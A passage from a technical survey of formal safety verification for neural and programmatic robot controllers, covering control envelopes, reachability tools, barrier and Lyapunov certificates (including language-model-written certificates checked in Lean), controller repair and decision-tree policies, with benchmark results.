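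The second study concerns neural networks for ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system whose decision table appeared in the first section. There is a separate network for each previous instruction to the pilot, and it selects the next one. Each has six hidden layers of 45 neurons, making these the largest networks in the study. The envelope and its proof came from earlier work. Teuber and colleagues analysed eight of the networks for encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. They left out the instruction "clear of conflict", as earlier researchers had.

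The networks that follow "do not climb" and "do not descend" each passed in about 20 minutes. The other six failed. N³V took between 2 and 83 minutes to find the first violation in each, and up to five and a half hours to list all the regions with violations, which numbered between 5,259 and 49,428 per network. In one violation, the pilot is already climbing at 1,500 feet per minute when the network orders a descent at the same rate. Six seconds later the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The two passes hold only for level flight. When the other aircraft may climb or descend, a partial search found violations for these networks as well.

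In the third study, a network steers an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it completed 30,000 test steps without a crash. N³V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the state space. The simulator had chosen the wind at random, and the dangerous sequences of gusts were so rare that none occurred in training or testing.

### Checking the network and the plant together

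The more common approach, *closed-loop reachability*, needs no envelope. A tool starts with a set of initial states, computes all the outputs the network could give for them, and then all the states the plant could reach before the next decision. It repeats this for every control cycle. If none of the computed states is unsafe, the system is safe for the period covered. The engineer needs only the network, the plant's equations and the starting set. A network can pass even if it would misbehave in states that the plant never reaches from that set.

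However, the tool has to enclose each set in a slightly larger one, often a variant of the zonotopes described earlier, and the excess grows with each cycle. Such proofs rarely extend beyond a few hundred time steps, as Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) observe in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*.

ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition that also compares theorem provers, has a separate category for these tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmark problems. The table shows a selection.

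| Problem | Hidden layers | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s | all four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor, 12 state variables | 3 of 64 | 5 s | one tool took 33 s and another 58 min |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 of 64 | 6 s | two tools took 2 and 7 min |
| The same robot, trained for robustness | 2 of 64 | 6 s | all four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
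| Spacecraft docking | 2 of 256 | 40 s | no tool proved it |

No network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons, and the longest period is 40 seconds. The set of solved problems hardly changed from 2025. The docking problem remains unsolved because the permitted speed depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. The two robot controllers differ only in training. The more robust one learned from whole sets of possible states instead of single points, which reduced one tool's verification time from 412 seconds to 2.3. Training may therefore affect verification as much as network size does.

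Teuber and colleagues tried four closed-loop tools from the 2022 competition on their own cruise control problem. One took 711 seconds to prove the car safe for 0.1 seconds from 0.009% of the states, and the other three reached no conclusion. N³V took 124 seconds to prove a retrained network safe for unlimited time on almost the whole state space. The comparison gives N³V an advantage, because Teuber and colleagues already had a proved envelope for this system, while the closed-loop tools had to compute the car's motion. N³V checks the network against that envelope, so it can't be used for a robot without a known one.

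Both approaches are far from handling the networks that drive modern robots. The survey *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scale and the limited range of expressible properties among the current challenges of network verification.

### Joining the two proofs in one prover

In VerSAILLE, KeYmaera X checks the proof about the envelope and N³V checks the network, but only a theorem proved on paper connects the two results. Mistakes can occur in this connection. For example, if the hybrid program measures speed in metres per second and the network expects kilometres per hour, both results may be correct even though the train is unsafe.

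Daggitt, Teuber and colleagues address this with a language called Vehicle. The engineer writes the condition on the network once. Vehicle translates it into queries for a network verifier and into a statement for a general theorem prover, where a proof about the rest of the system can use it. The 2026 version supports the theorem provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

In their first example, a car has to stay on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind can change by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25. The network receives the current reading x₀ and the previous one x₁, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The proof that the car never leaves the road needs only this fact about the network:

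|c + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25 whenever |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25.

If the readings are 1 and 0.5, for example, c must lie between −2.75 and −0.25, so that the car steers back towards the middle. Daggitt and colleagues completed the proof for unlimited time in all four provers. The model treats time as a series of whole steps, so the proof does not cover the car's position between them.

The second example has continuous dynamics. A medical device gives repeated doses of an antibiotic, and a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons chooses each dose from five measurements of the patient. The network must choose doses so that the current concentration plus the peak concentration that the new dose will add stays within the safe limit. If the limit is 40 units and the patient is at 25, the new dose may add at most 15 at its peak. This condition only rules out doses that are too high, so a network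 that never gives any medicine would also meet it. A proof of about 1,200 lines in Rocq shows that no sequence of doses that meet the condition ever exceeds the limit, provided that the time between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak. The network verifier Marabou confirmed that the trained network meets the condition.

The provers accept Marabou's answer as an assumption without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could still lead to a false conclusion. Some network verifiers can already output proofs, and Imandra has a verified checker for them, which Daggitt and colleagues plan to connect. Vehicle also cannot yet use N³V, because the two tools require different file formats. It therefore cannot yet handle conditions with squares, such as the train's guard.

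### A small safety module behind a large model

Many new robots run on *foundation models*, large networks pretrained on text, images or both. These have hundreds of millions of parameters or more, too many for the methods above. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, avoid the problem by changing the architecture. In their system, FEARL, the large model interprets the camera image and the instruction, then passes a short list of numbers between −1 and 1 to a safety module, a small network with two layers of 32 neurons. The safety module also reads simple sensors such as a laser rangefinder, and it makes the final choice of action.

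The safety rules refer only to the simple sensors. Indoors, for example, the robot must not drive forward when the rangefinder measures less than 0.2 metres straight ahead. The verifier checks that the safety module obeys each rule for *every* list of numbers the large model could send. A verified module therefore obeys the rules even if the large model completely misinterprets the image or the instruction.

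The module does not obey the rules on every input, so the verifier divides the input space into a certified part and a remainder. In the certified part, the robot carries out the module's action directly. In the remainder, a shield checks the action first. The table gives simulation results.

| Task | Certified share | Verification time | Violations without shield | Success without and with shield |
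|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 23 s | 0% | 100% and 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 25 min | 1.3% | 73.1% and 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, pretrained robot model | 91.2% | 45 min | 2.7% | 80.1% and 68.2% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 55 min | 1.6% | 89.6% and 87.2% |

With the shield, no violations occurred in any task. Corsi and colleagues call the loss in performance small, but for the pretrained robot model it was 12 percentage points, even though the shield replaced only about 1% of the actions. A few interventions at the wrong moments can evidently make a task fail, which is a good reason to make the network itself safer instead of relying on the shield.

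They also ran a variant of the indoor policy on a real Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm, in a space of 2.5 by 1.8 metres. The robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 trials with the shield and equally often without it. It had no collisions in the shielded trials, while 28% of the unshielded trials ended in a collision. The difference is encouraging, but 18 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 19%.

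The guarantee is weaker than VerSAILLE's in two ways. First, the verifier uses random samples. In the simulated tasks, it ensures with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume contains violations, and for the real robot the confidence was 97.6%. Because this volume is a share of the input space, a robot that often visits the faulty part could break the rules more than 0.5% of the time. Second, the verifier shows that the module obeys the rules, but Corsi and colleagues have no counterpart to the dL proof to show that a robot obeying them can never hit anything. The rules also depend on the sensors working. When a laser beam returns no valid reading, the real robot's software sets the distance to the maximum of 3 metres, so it treats a surface that the laser cannot detect as open space.

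### What to do when the verification fails

Most of the networks in this section failed at first. Teuber and colleagues retrained their cruise control network where it went wrong, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions that N³V had listed. After two rounds, the network took only permitted actions except when the cars were almost touching, at relative distances below 0.08 in the model's units. Each time, they could reuse the dL proof and the monitor formula and had to repeat only the network check.

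Retraining, however, changes the whole network and may create new faults while removing old ones. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, instead change individual decisions. Their method, ReachECO, works on learned controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. Such a controller can run as a digital circuit. To repair it, ReachECO adds a small patch that corrects the action in the chosen cells and leaves the other cells' actions unchanged.

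The right cells are hard to find because the decision that caused a crash may have come long before it. ReachECO runs a closed-loop reachability analysis until it meets an unsafe state, then looks for another action one step earlier that avoids it. If there is none, it goes back another step and searches for a safe sequence of two actions, and so on. Different repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one assignment that satisfies them all. The analysis then resumes with the repaired controller. If the set of reachable states stops growing, the controller is safe for unlimited time, which reachability tools normally cannot establish.

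Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise control controllers in this way and guaranteed that all five would remain safe for unlimited time. Each repair took about 19 seconds when they specified only that the cars must not collide. When they also specified the states from which a collision is unavoidable, repair took about 2 seconds and altered 8% of the controller's decisions. Retraining the same type of controller with the same information took 25 seconds and altered 97%. The controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after repair.

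ReachECO also certified three controllers for the spacecraft docking problem, up to the moment of docking. Kresse and colleagues built these controllers themselves, so the competition's version, which uses a conventional network, is still unsolved. In a third task, a simulated car had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 test runs, but the analysis reported a possible violation after three steps. Changing 39 cells was enough to certify the car's controller. Either the tests had missed a rare fault or the analysis was too pessimistic, in which case the repair was unnecessary but did little harm. All three systems have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the most important open problem.

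Another option is to restrict the guarantee to the states in which the network passed. In the competition, for instance, one tool could prove the docking controller safe only after halving the range of starting speeds. With VerSAILLE, the envelope may permit the car to drive from a verified state into the region where the network failed. The engineer therefore also has to prove that the car cannot get there, or hand control to a fallback action when it does. Teuber and colleagues suggest emergency braking for the small region that remained after retraining. The monitor then has to intervene only when the cars are almost touching.

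## Training a controller together with its certificate

Most of the networks in the previous section failed verification at first, partly because they had been trained without regard to the proof that would follow. Another approach trains the controller together with a *certificate*, a function of the state that guarantees the system is stable or safe if it satisfies certain inequalities. Training adjusts both until the inequalities seem to hold, and a verifier then checks whether they do.

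### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* V proves that a system settles at a chosen resting point, for example that a drone returns to its hovering position after a gust. It resembles a measure of energy that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. If the resting point is the origin and the system with its controller follows x′ = f(x), the conditions are

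V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for every other x.

The rate at which V changes along the motion, ∇V · f, depends only on the current state, because the differential equation gives the direction of motion at each state. If this rate is negative in every state, V falls along every trajectory, so the trajectories don't need to be simulated.

One small benchmark problem has the equations x₁′ = −x₁³ + x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂. For V = x₁² + x₂², the rate of change is

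2x₁(−x₁³ + x₂) + 2x₂(−x₁ − x₂) = −2x₁⁴ − 2x₂²,

which is negative everywhere except at the origin. This V also grows without limit in every direction, so the system converges to the origin from any starting state.

For most systems the inequalities hold only in some region around the resting point. The guarantee then covers a *region of attraction*, a set of the form V(x) ≤ c that lies entirely within the checked region. A trajectory cannot leave this set, because V would have to rise. The guarantee excludes the rest of the checked region because a trajectory that starts there could leave the region while V is still falling, and the proof does not apply outside it.

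### Barrier functions as filters on actions

A drone can settle at its hovering position after hitting a wall, so stability does not imply safety. A *barrier function* h proves safety with three conditions:

- h(x) ≥ 0 in every starting state.
- h(x) < 0 in every unsafe state.
- ∇h(x) · f(x) > 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

To reach an unsafe state, h would have to fall through zero, but the third condition makes it rise there. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use a version of this condition that must hold wherever h ≥ 0:

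∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ −α·h(x), for some α > 0.

It lets h fall, but more slowly as h approaches zero. The train's spare distance d = e − p − v²/(2B) from the first section is a barrier function of this kind, because d is negative whenever the train has passed e and constant under full braking.

A *control barrier function* requires only that in every state with h ≥ 0, at least one available action satisfies the inequality, so it is not tied to a particular controller. Any action that satisfies the inequality is safe, so the function can be used to filter the actions of a learned controller. The filter leaves an action unchanged if it satisfies the inequality and otherwise replaces it with the closest action that does.

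If the train accelerates at rate a, its spare distance changes at the rate −v(1 + a/B). The filter therefore permits

a ≤ B(αd/v − 1).

With B = 1 m/s² and α = 0.3 per second, a train travelling at 20 m/s with 300 metres left has d = 100 and a limit of 0.5 m/s², so it may accelerate fully. At 250 metres the limit is −0.25 m/s², which means gentle braking, and at 200 metres it is −1 m/s², which means full braking. CESAR's guard for the same train allows only full acceleration or full braking.

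The inequality assumes the controller can react at every instant. If α were 1, the filter would permit full acceleration with 230 metres left. A controller that acts every two seconds would use up 61.5 metres of spare distance when it had only 30, so the train could no longer stop before e.

Finding a suitable h takes the same insight as finding a loop invariant, and choosing the remaining distance e − p as h fails for the same reason as before. Checking a proposed h is easier. Li and colleagues point out that if the action enters the equations linearly, the verifier needs to try only the extreme actions, which for the train are full braking and full acceleration.

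### The learning loop

Engineers used to construct certificates by hand from the physics of each system. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *Fossil 2.0*, describe a tool that finds them with a counterexample-guided loop:

1. The tool samples states from the region of interest, typically 500 or 1,000.
2. It trains a neural network V on these samples. For a Lyapunov function, the training penalty grows with the amount by which V is negative or its rate of change is positive. If the system needs a controller, a second network trains at the same time, with a penalty for moving away from the resting point.
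3. An SMT solver searches the whole continuous region for a state that violates a condition. The tool adds any such state to the samples and returns to training.

The tool builds the network without constant terms and with activation functions that are zero at zero, so V(0) = 0 holds without training.

In one example, Fossil took 50 seconds to find a controller for an inverted pendulum and two functions that certify it. These functions prove that from any angle and angular velocity between −2 and 2, the pendulum reaches a small region around the upright position, never leaves the range from −3 to 3 on the way, and then stays close to upright.

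Edwards and colleagues ran Fossil ten times on each of 17 problems, and seven to ten of the runs on each problem succeeded. The largest problem had eight state variables and took about two minutes on average, but it did not require Fossil to find a controller. The problems that did had two or three state variables, and their control networks had fewer than ten neurons in the hidden layer. Training does not try simple functions first. On the two-variable benchmark above, which x₁² + x₂² solves, Fossil averaged 5.6 seconds and failed in one run out of ten.

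The same loop of learner and verifier can prove other properties, with only the inequalities changed. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, divides such a proof into a *proof rule* and a certificate. The proof rule is a theorem that a system has a certain property if a function with certain features exists, and the certificate is a trained network with those features. There are rules for proving that a system reaches a goal while avoiding obstacles, for proving that a program terminates, and for bounding the probability of failure under random disturbances. Abate identifies scalability as an acute need for physical systems.

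### When finding no violation is a proof

The fastest way to look for violations is a gradient search, which starts from many states at once and moves each in the direction that brings the inequality closest to failing. Any violation it finds is real, but finding none does not prove that the inequality holds everywhere, since the search may have missed a small region.

If an SMT solver reports that no state in a region violates a certificate's conditions, this proves that the conditions hold throughout the region. Certificates with sines or common activation functions such as tanh often need the solver dReal, which works with a small numerical tolerance. If dReal reports no violation, that is also a proof. Its other answer means only that a violation exists when the constraints are loosened slightly, which neither proves nor refutes the original conditions.

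Neural network verifiers such as α,β-CROWN prove inequalities by *branch and bound*. They compute a guaranteed lower bound on an expression over a box of states and split the box if the bound is too low. For example, to prove that x² − x + 0.3 is positive for all x between 0 and 1, a crude method takes the smallest x² and the largest x separately. This gives a bound of 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7, which is too low to prove the claim. On an interval of width 0.04, the same method is off by at most 0.04. The true minimum is 0.05, so splitting the range into 25 such intervals proves the claim. α,β-CROWN uses tighter bounds made of linear functions and processes tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. If it runs out of time before settling every box, it returns "unknown".

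V and its rate of change are both zero at the resting point, so the strict inequalities hold by a margin that shrinks to zero near it, and a solver with a tolerance cannot confirm them there. Fossil therefore leaves out a small ball around the origin when it uses dReal to check a Lyapunov function. The result is weaker than convergence, because it doesn't show what happens inside the ball. That may not matter for a drone that only has to hover within a few centimetres of a point, as long as the proof also shows that the drone stays within that distance.

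Abate mentions work that replaces the SMT solver with a statistical guarantee calculated from the training samples. This avoids the solver's limits on size and does not require a full model, but the guarantee is not certain, so some violations may remain.

### Neural controllers with larger certified regions

The counterexample loop works best when it starts from a controller that already nearly works. Otherwise new counterexamples can accumulate faster than training removes them. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a first stage that estimates the region of attraction. This stage trains V to resemble a function, described in a theorem by Zubov, that is 0 at the resting point and rises to 1 exactly at the edge of the true region of attraction.

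Li and colleagues draw training states from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region. Training only on states from inside would do nothing to enlarge the region, and training only on states from outside could make it collapse. Uniform random sampling rarely hits the inside because the region can be very small. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, the final region filled less than 1% of the training domain. The method also enlarges the domain whenever a converging trajectory passes outside it. The second stage is the usual counterexample loop, except that a gradient search replaces the solver. α,β-CROWN then verifies the finished controller and certificate.

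The certified regions had between 5 and 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. The difference in width is much smaller, especially in high dimensions. In six dimensions, a region seven times as wide in every direction has more than 100,000 times the volume. On the systems that the team could formally verify, α,β-CROWN was between 40 and 10,000 times faster than dReal.

Training can also make a certificate easier to verify. In *certified training*, the penalty depends on α,β-CROWN's lower bound over a box of states instead of the values at single points, so training raises the same number that the verifier later compares with zero. Li and colleagues report in their 2026 tutorial that, for a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane, with six state variables, verification was five times faster after certified training than after training on counterexamples.

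All these methods need the equations of motion. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) derives them from recorded motions. The engineer lists terms that may occur in the equations, such as the sine of a joint angle, and the data determine the coefficients. If the measurements contain errors, the Lyapunov conditions must hold for every set of coefficients that fits the data, which makes this a robust control problem. An SMT solver checks the conditions outside a small ball around the resting point. Hu and colleagues use a linear approximation to prove stability inside the ball, which completes the proof. The proof still depends on the list of terms, because if the list omits friction, the model will omit it too, however much data is collected.

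### Certificates written by a language model

A neural certificate is a long formula that is hard for any solver to check. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write the certificate and the controller as short formulas. A program tests each proposal on several thousand sampled states and returns any violations to the model. If there are none, the program turns the certificate's conditions into separate claims and sends each to SMT solvers or to the proof assistant Lean.

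The solvers have 30 seconds per claim. Claims they can't settle go to Lean, where the language model writes a proof and revises it after each error message, for up to six rounds and 15 minutes per claim. As in the KeYmaera X pipeline described earlier, the model cannot change the claim it is trying to prove. If a claim is still unsettled, the model proposes a new certificate, up to five in total. Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean that the conditions imply stability or safety.

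Their worked example has two state variables and two controls, each limited to the range from −1 to 1:

```
x₁′ = x₂ + u₀
x₂′ = −0.3·x₁ − 0.2·(1 + cos x₁)·x₂ − 0.1·x₁³ + u₁
```

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). The language model proposed

h = 1 − x₁² − x₂², u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²).

The claim is that the system never leaves the circle of radius 1 around the origin. It has four conditions:

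1. **The controls respect their limits.** The size of x/(1 + x²) is never more than 1/2. The solver cvc5 proved this.
2. **h is not negative at the start.** Within 0.6 of the origin, h is at least 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Z3 proved this.
3. **h is negative in the unsafe region.** The nearest unsafe point is about 1.83 from the origin, where h is about −2.3. Z3 proved this too.
4. **h rises on the circle where h = 0.** No solver proved this. Z3 cannot handle the cosine, dReal needs limits on the variables that this problem does not state, and cvc5 ran out of time.

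The fourth condition went to Lean. The rate of change of h is

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)·x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)·x₂².

On the circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1, so neither square exceeds 1. The first two terms are then at least x₁² and x₂², which add up to 1. The product x₁x₂ lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative, because a cosine is never below −1. The total is therefore at least 0.3. This proof needs only one fact about the cosine, while the solver had to handle the whole expression. The model's first two attempts failed because of a wrong theorem name and a misapplied theorem, and Lean accepted the third.

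### Results on 105 systems

Cao and colleagues collected 233 problems from earlier publications and kept 80 after removing duplicates and disguised simple cases. Only seven of the 80 had five or more state variables, so the team added 11 harder versions of existing problems and 14 new ones with five to ten state variables. The table shows how many certificates each version of the method found and proved.

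| Version | From the literature (80) | Harder versions (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| SMT solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| SMT solvers and Lean | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

The full method verified 77.1% of the problems, 17.1 percentage points more than single proposals. The single proposals could use both kinds of prover, and they did better than either prover alone with feedback, so having both provers seems to matter at least as much as being able to try again.

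In a separate comparison, the SMT solvers had 15 minutes per condition to prove the 81 successful certificates on their own. They proved 59, and the other 22 were all for systems with non-polynomial terms such as sines. Lean alone proved 64 but took nearly ten minutes per successful certificate, compared with four seconds for the solvers. The combined method sent only 43 of the 296 conditions to Lean. The results for the other 253 depend on the solvers being correct, as does the arithmetic in most KeYmaera X proofs.

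The model needed detailed error messages to repair most of the failed Lean proofs. The first proof failed for 26 conditions. The model repaired 21 of these proofs when it was given the type of error, its location and suggested theorems, 17 when it was given Lean's raw output, and one when it was told only that the proof had failed.

Cao and colleagues also ran five earlier methods on the problems each could handle, 51 in total. Together they solved 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those results held without numerical tolerances or excluded regions. LLM2Cert solved 40. Fossil 2.0 solved 8 of 49, far below the success rates in its own paper, which shows how much such rates depend on the choice of problems. Abate helped to create both LLM2Cert and Fossil, so an unfair test of Fossil seems unlikely. The method in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear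 Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) solved only four of eight problems, but all four results met the exact conditions.

Successful runs took about eight minutes and 15,000 tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes) on average. Of the 24 failed runs, ten ran out of time during a Lean proof, six produced no usable certificate within the 40-minute limit, and one was stopped by the model provider's limit on requests. The systems in the failed runs may still have certificates, and longer runs might succeed on some of them.

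The results on the eight new systems are encouraging because these systems have more state variables than those for which Fossil found controllers. But Cao and colleagues constructed the eight systems themselves, and a seven-joint arm has fourteen state variables and much longer equations. The controllers are also short formulas chosen to suit a proof. They keep the system away from danger or bring it to rest, but do not perform a task such as picking up a cup.

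### Certificates and hybrid programs

The certificates in this section are mostly for systems that follow one differential equation, or one fixed rule for the next time step. A robot that changes gear or puts a foot on the ground switches between several equations, and its speed may jump on contact. Barrier functions exist for such systems, but they need extra conditions for every switch and jump. The LLM2Cert benchmark leaves out systems with jumps. In a hybrid program, switches and jumps are ordinary program steps, which the proof rules already cover.

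Delays are also easier to express in a hybrid program. The train model already includes the longest time T between two decisions, and a hybrid program can store an old sensor reading in a variable. A continuous-time certificate for a fixed controller assumes instant reactions. To cover a reading that arrives half a second late, an engineer would have to add the earlier states to its model, which makes the model larger.

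CESAR's guards keep parameters such as B as symbols, so each train gets its own stopping distance. LLM2Cert also allows parameters that can lie anywhere in an interval, but its certificate must not contain the parameters and must hold for the whole interval. A single certificate for trains with different brakes would therefore have to be based on the weakest brakes.

For a learned controller, the most important difference is the range of actions permitted in each state. Fossil and LLM2Cert certify a single controller that takes exactly one action in each state, whereas a control barrier function, like a control envelope, permits a range of actions. *Control Closure Certificates* (Murali, Oumer and Zamani, 2025) also works with controllers that offer a set of actions in each state. It extends certificates to goals such as returning to a region repeatedly, as a robot must if it has to recharge.

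A certificate can also be valid without covering as many states as possible. CESAR looks for the largest safe set, whereas LLM2Cert accepts any certificate that meets the conditions. In the worked example, LLM2Cert certified a circle of radius 1, although the unsafe region begins 1.83 from the origin. A controller confined to that circle would be safe but could not use the space outside it.

An engineer could combine the two approaches by using a barrier function as a candidate for the differential invariant that a dL proof needs for the plant, and describing switching and delays in the rest of the hybrid program. This would work best for polynomial certificates, because the arithmetic at the end of a dL proof is decidable for polynomials but not for networks with tanh activations.

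## Learning robot policies that are themselves programs

The controllers that LLM2Cert certified were formulas of a line or two, which made the proofs much easier. An engineer can aim for the same simplicity by having the learning algorithm produce a short program instead of a neural network. Such a program has few branches, and a verifier can analyse each one separately. A program that chooses between two linear formulas has only two cases to check, whereas even a small ReLU network can divide the state space into thousands of regions. The branches can also correspond to parts of the task, with one formula for getting round an obstacle, for example, and another for approaching the target.

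A common form is the *decision tree*, a series of comparisons such as "is the speed above 2?" that leads to a single action. A tree with 50 end points divides the state space into 50 boxes with one action each.

Programs are harder to train than neural networks. Reinforcement learning improves a network through many small changes to its weights, but a branch can't be added to a program gradually. Researchers therefore either train a network first and then find a program that imitates it, or search among programs directly.

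### Programs that imitate a network

Imitation tends to fail if the program learns only from states that the network visits, because the program's first mistake takes it to a state for which it has no example. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, let the program control the system and record what the network would have done in each state the program reaches. They add these examples to the training data and train a new program.

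Their method, VIPER, also gives more weight to states in which a mistake has worse consequences. A train that brakes needlessly with a clear kilometre ahead loses only a few seconds, but one travelling at 20 m/s, 230 metres before e, will overrun if it accelerates instead of braking. A program that copies 99% of the network's decisions is therefore still unsafe if it misses the decision to brake.

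VIPER's decision trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and earned perfect scores in the video game Pong, a simplified version of Pong, and cart-pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. The verifier found a case where the simplified Pong tree loses, and the researchers fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer. Their safety proof for cart-pole covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the motion. Large trees are also hard to read, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people cannot work through a deep tree's computations themselves.

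*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) used a richer kind of program to drive a simulated racing car. The engineer supplies a *sketch*, which fixes the program's general form but leaves its conditions and numbers open. The racing program could switch between PID controllers, which are standard formulas that calculate a control signal from an error, its sum over time and its rate of change.

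The programs were slower than the network they imitated, taking 62 seconds a lap instead of 54 on an easy track and 159 instead of 110 on a harder one. However, they finished all four tracks that were new to them, while the network crashed on every one. One proof showed that the accelerator command changes by less than 0.49 between time steps if the engine speed has been nearly constant, but none showed that the car stays on the track.

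A year later, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) reduced the loss in performance by repeating the imitation. Its method, PROPEL, adds a neural network's output to the program's, trains the network to improve the combined output, and then finds a new program that imitates the combination. On one track, the median lap time was 94 seconds, compared with 108 for a single imitation and 79 for a network.

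On the hardest track, the network crashed in 92% of training runs, while PROPEL's programs crashed in 16% and had a median lap time of 257 seconds. Learning made the programs faster but less reliable than the simple handwritten controller PROPEL started from, which took 403 seconds and never crashed.

In *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning*, Anderson (2023) keeps the network and uses a verifiable program as a shield alongside it, because such a program is unlikely to perform as well as a network.

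### Searching with a verifier in the loop

A verifier can guide a direct search for programs, which needs no neural network to imitate. *Formal synthesis of analytic controllers* (Verdier, 2020) uses genetic programming, which changes and recombines candidate formulas and keeps the most successful. It then uses counterexamples to refine the candidates until one is proved correct. The resulting formulas are short enough to run on small processors with little memory.

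Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, take a program that reinforcement learning has produced and adjust its numbers until a verifier accepts it. They illustrate their tool, VEL, with an oscillator whose position is x₁, whose velocity is x₂ and whose control input is u:

```
x₁′ = x₂
x₂′ = (1 − x₁²)·x₂ − x₁ + u
```

The oscillator starts with x₁ within 0.01 of −0.5 and x₂ within 0.01 of 0.5. After six seconds, both must be within 0.05 of zero. On the way, the oscillator must avoid an obstacle, the region where x₁ is between −0.3 and −0.25 and x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.35. The program picks a new u every 0.05 seconds:

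```
if   28.33·x₁ + 4.23·x₂ + 4.16 ≥ 0
then u =  6.79·x₁ −  8.56·x₂ + 0.35
else u = 11.01·x₁ − 13.50·x₂ + 8.71
```

At the start, the left side of the condition is about −7.9, so the program uses the `else` formula, which steers the oscillator away from the obstacle. The whole obstacle lies on this side of the condition. With x₂ = 0.3, for example, the condition becomes true at x₁ = −0.19, just beyond the obstacle's edge at −0.25. The `then` formula now takes over and is meant to lead the oscillator to the target. (The published formula probably lacks a minus sign before 6.79. As printed, it pushes the oscillator out of the target again, whereas with the minus sign the oscillator comes to rest at x₁ ≈ 0.045, just inside.)

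The program reached the target in extensive simulations, but the first attempt at a proof failed. VEL uses Flow* to enclose all the states the oscillator could be in during each time step. The enclosures kept growing, and the last one was too large to fit inside the target, although the program may still have been correct.

VEL measures how far the enclosures violate the requirement instead of using a counterexample, which would be of limited use because the oscillator may never reach the violating state. If the last enclosure extends to x₁ = 0.08 and the target ends at 0.05, the violation is 0.03. VEL then makes small random changes to the program's numbers, runs Flow* on each version, and moves the numbers in the direction that reduces the violation. When the violation reaches zero, the program is proved correct. The process took 26 seconds for the oscillator. The changes may improve the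 oscillator's actual motion, or they may only make the motion easier to enclose.

VEL produced a proved program for each of the 14 benchmark problems. Seven passed at the first attempt, and the other seven needed the loop. Wang and Zhu also trained neural networks for the same tasks and tried to verify them with two existing tools. The table shows a selection of the results, with those from Verisig, one of the two tools, in the last column.

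| Problem | First attempt | Checking the final program | Total with the loop | Verisig on a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | failed | 1.7 s | 26 s | no proof |
| Cruise control | failed | 5.6 s | 196 s | 1,512 s |
| Cart on a spring, unlimited time | failed | 0.9 s | 151 s | no proof |
| Cart-pole | passed | 9.0 s | – | no proof |
| Mountain car | passed | 233 s | – | 52 s |

Programs were usually much faster to check, which matters because the loop has to run the verifier many times. The proofs assume that the system starts in a small region, as in the oscillator example, and most cover a fixed length of time. On three problems, Wang and Zhu also proved that the system always returns to a certain region, which extends the guarantee to unlimited time. All the proofs rely on Flow*, and Qian and Platzer later found faults in its implementation.

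### Retraining from the states that fail

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses failed proofs to retrain decision trees. Its verifier starts with a box of possible states and splits it along the tree's comparisons into smaller boxes, so that the tree chooses a single action within each. For each smaller box, it then computes a region containing every state reachable in the next step. If a box leaves the safe region, VESPA traces it back to earlier states, ten steps back for cart-pole. Half of the new training episodes then start from these earlier states, which ordinary training might never visit.

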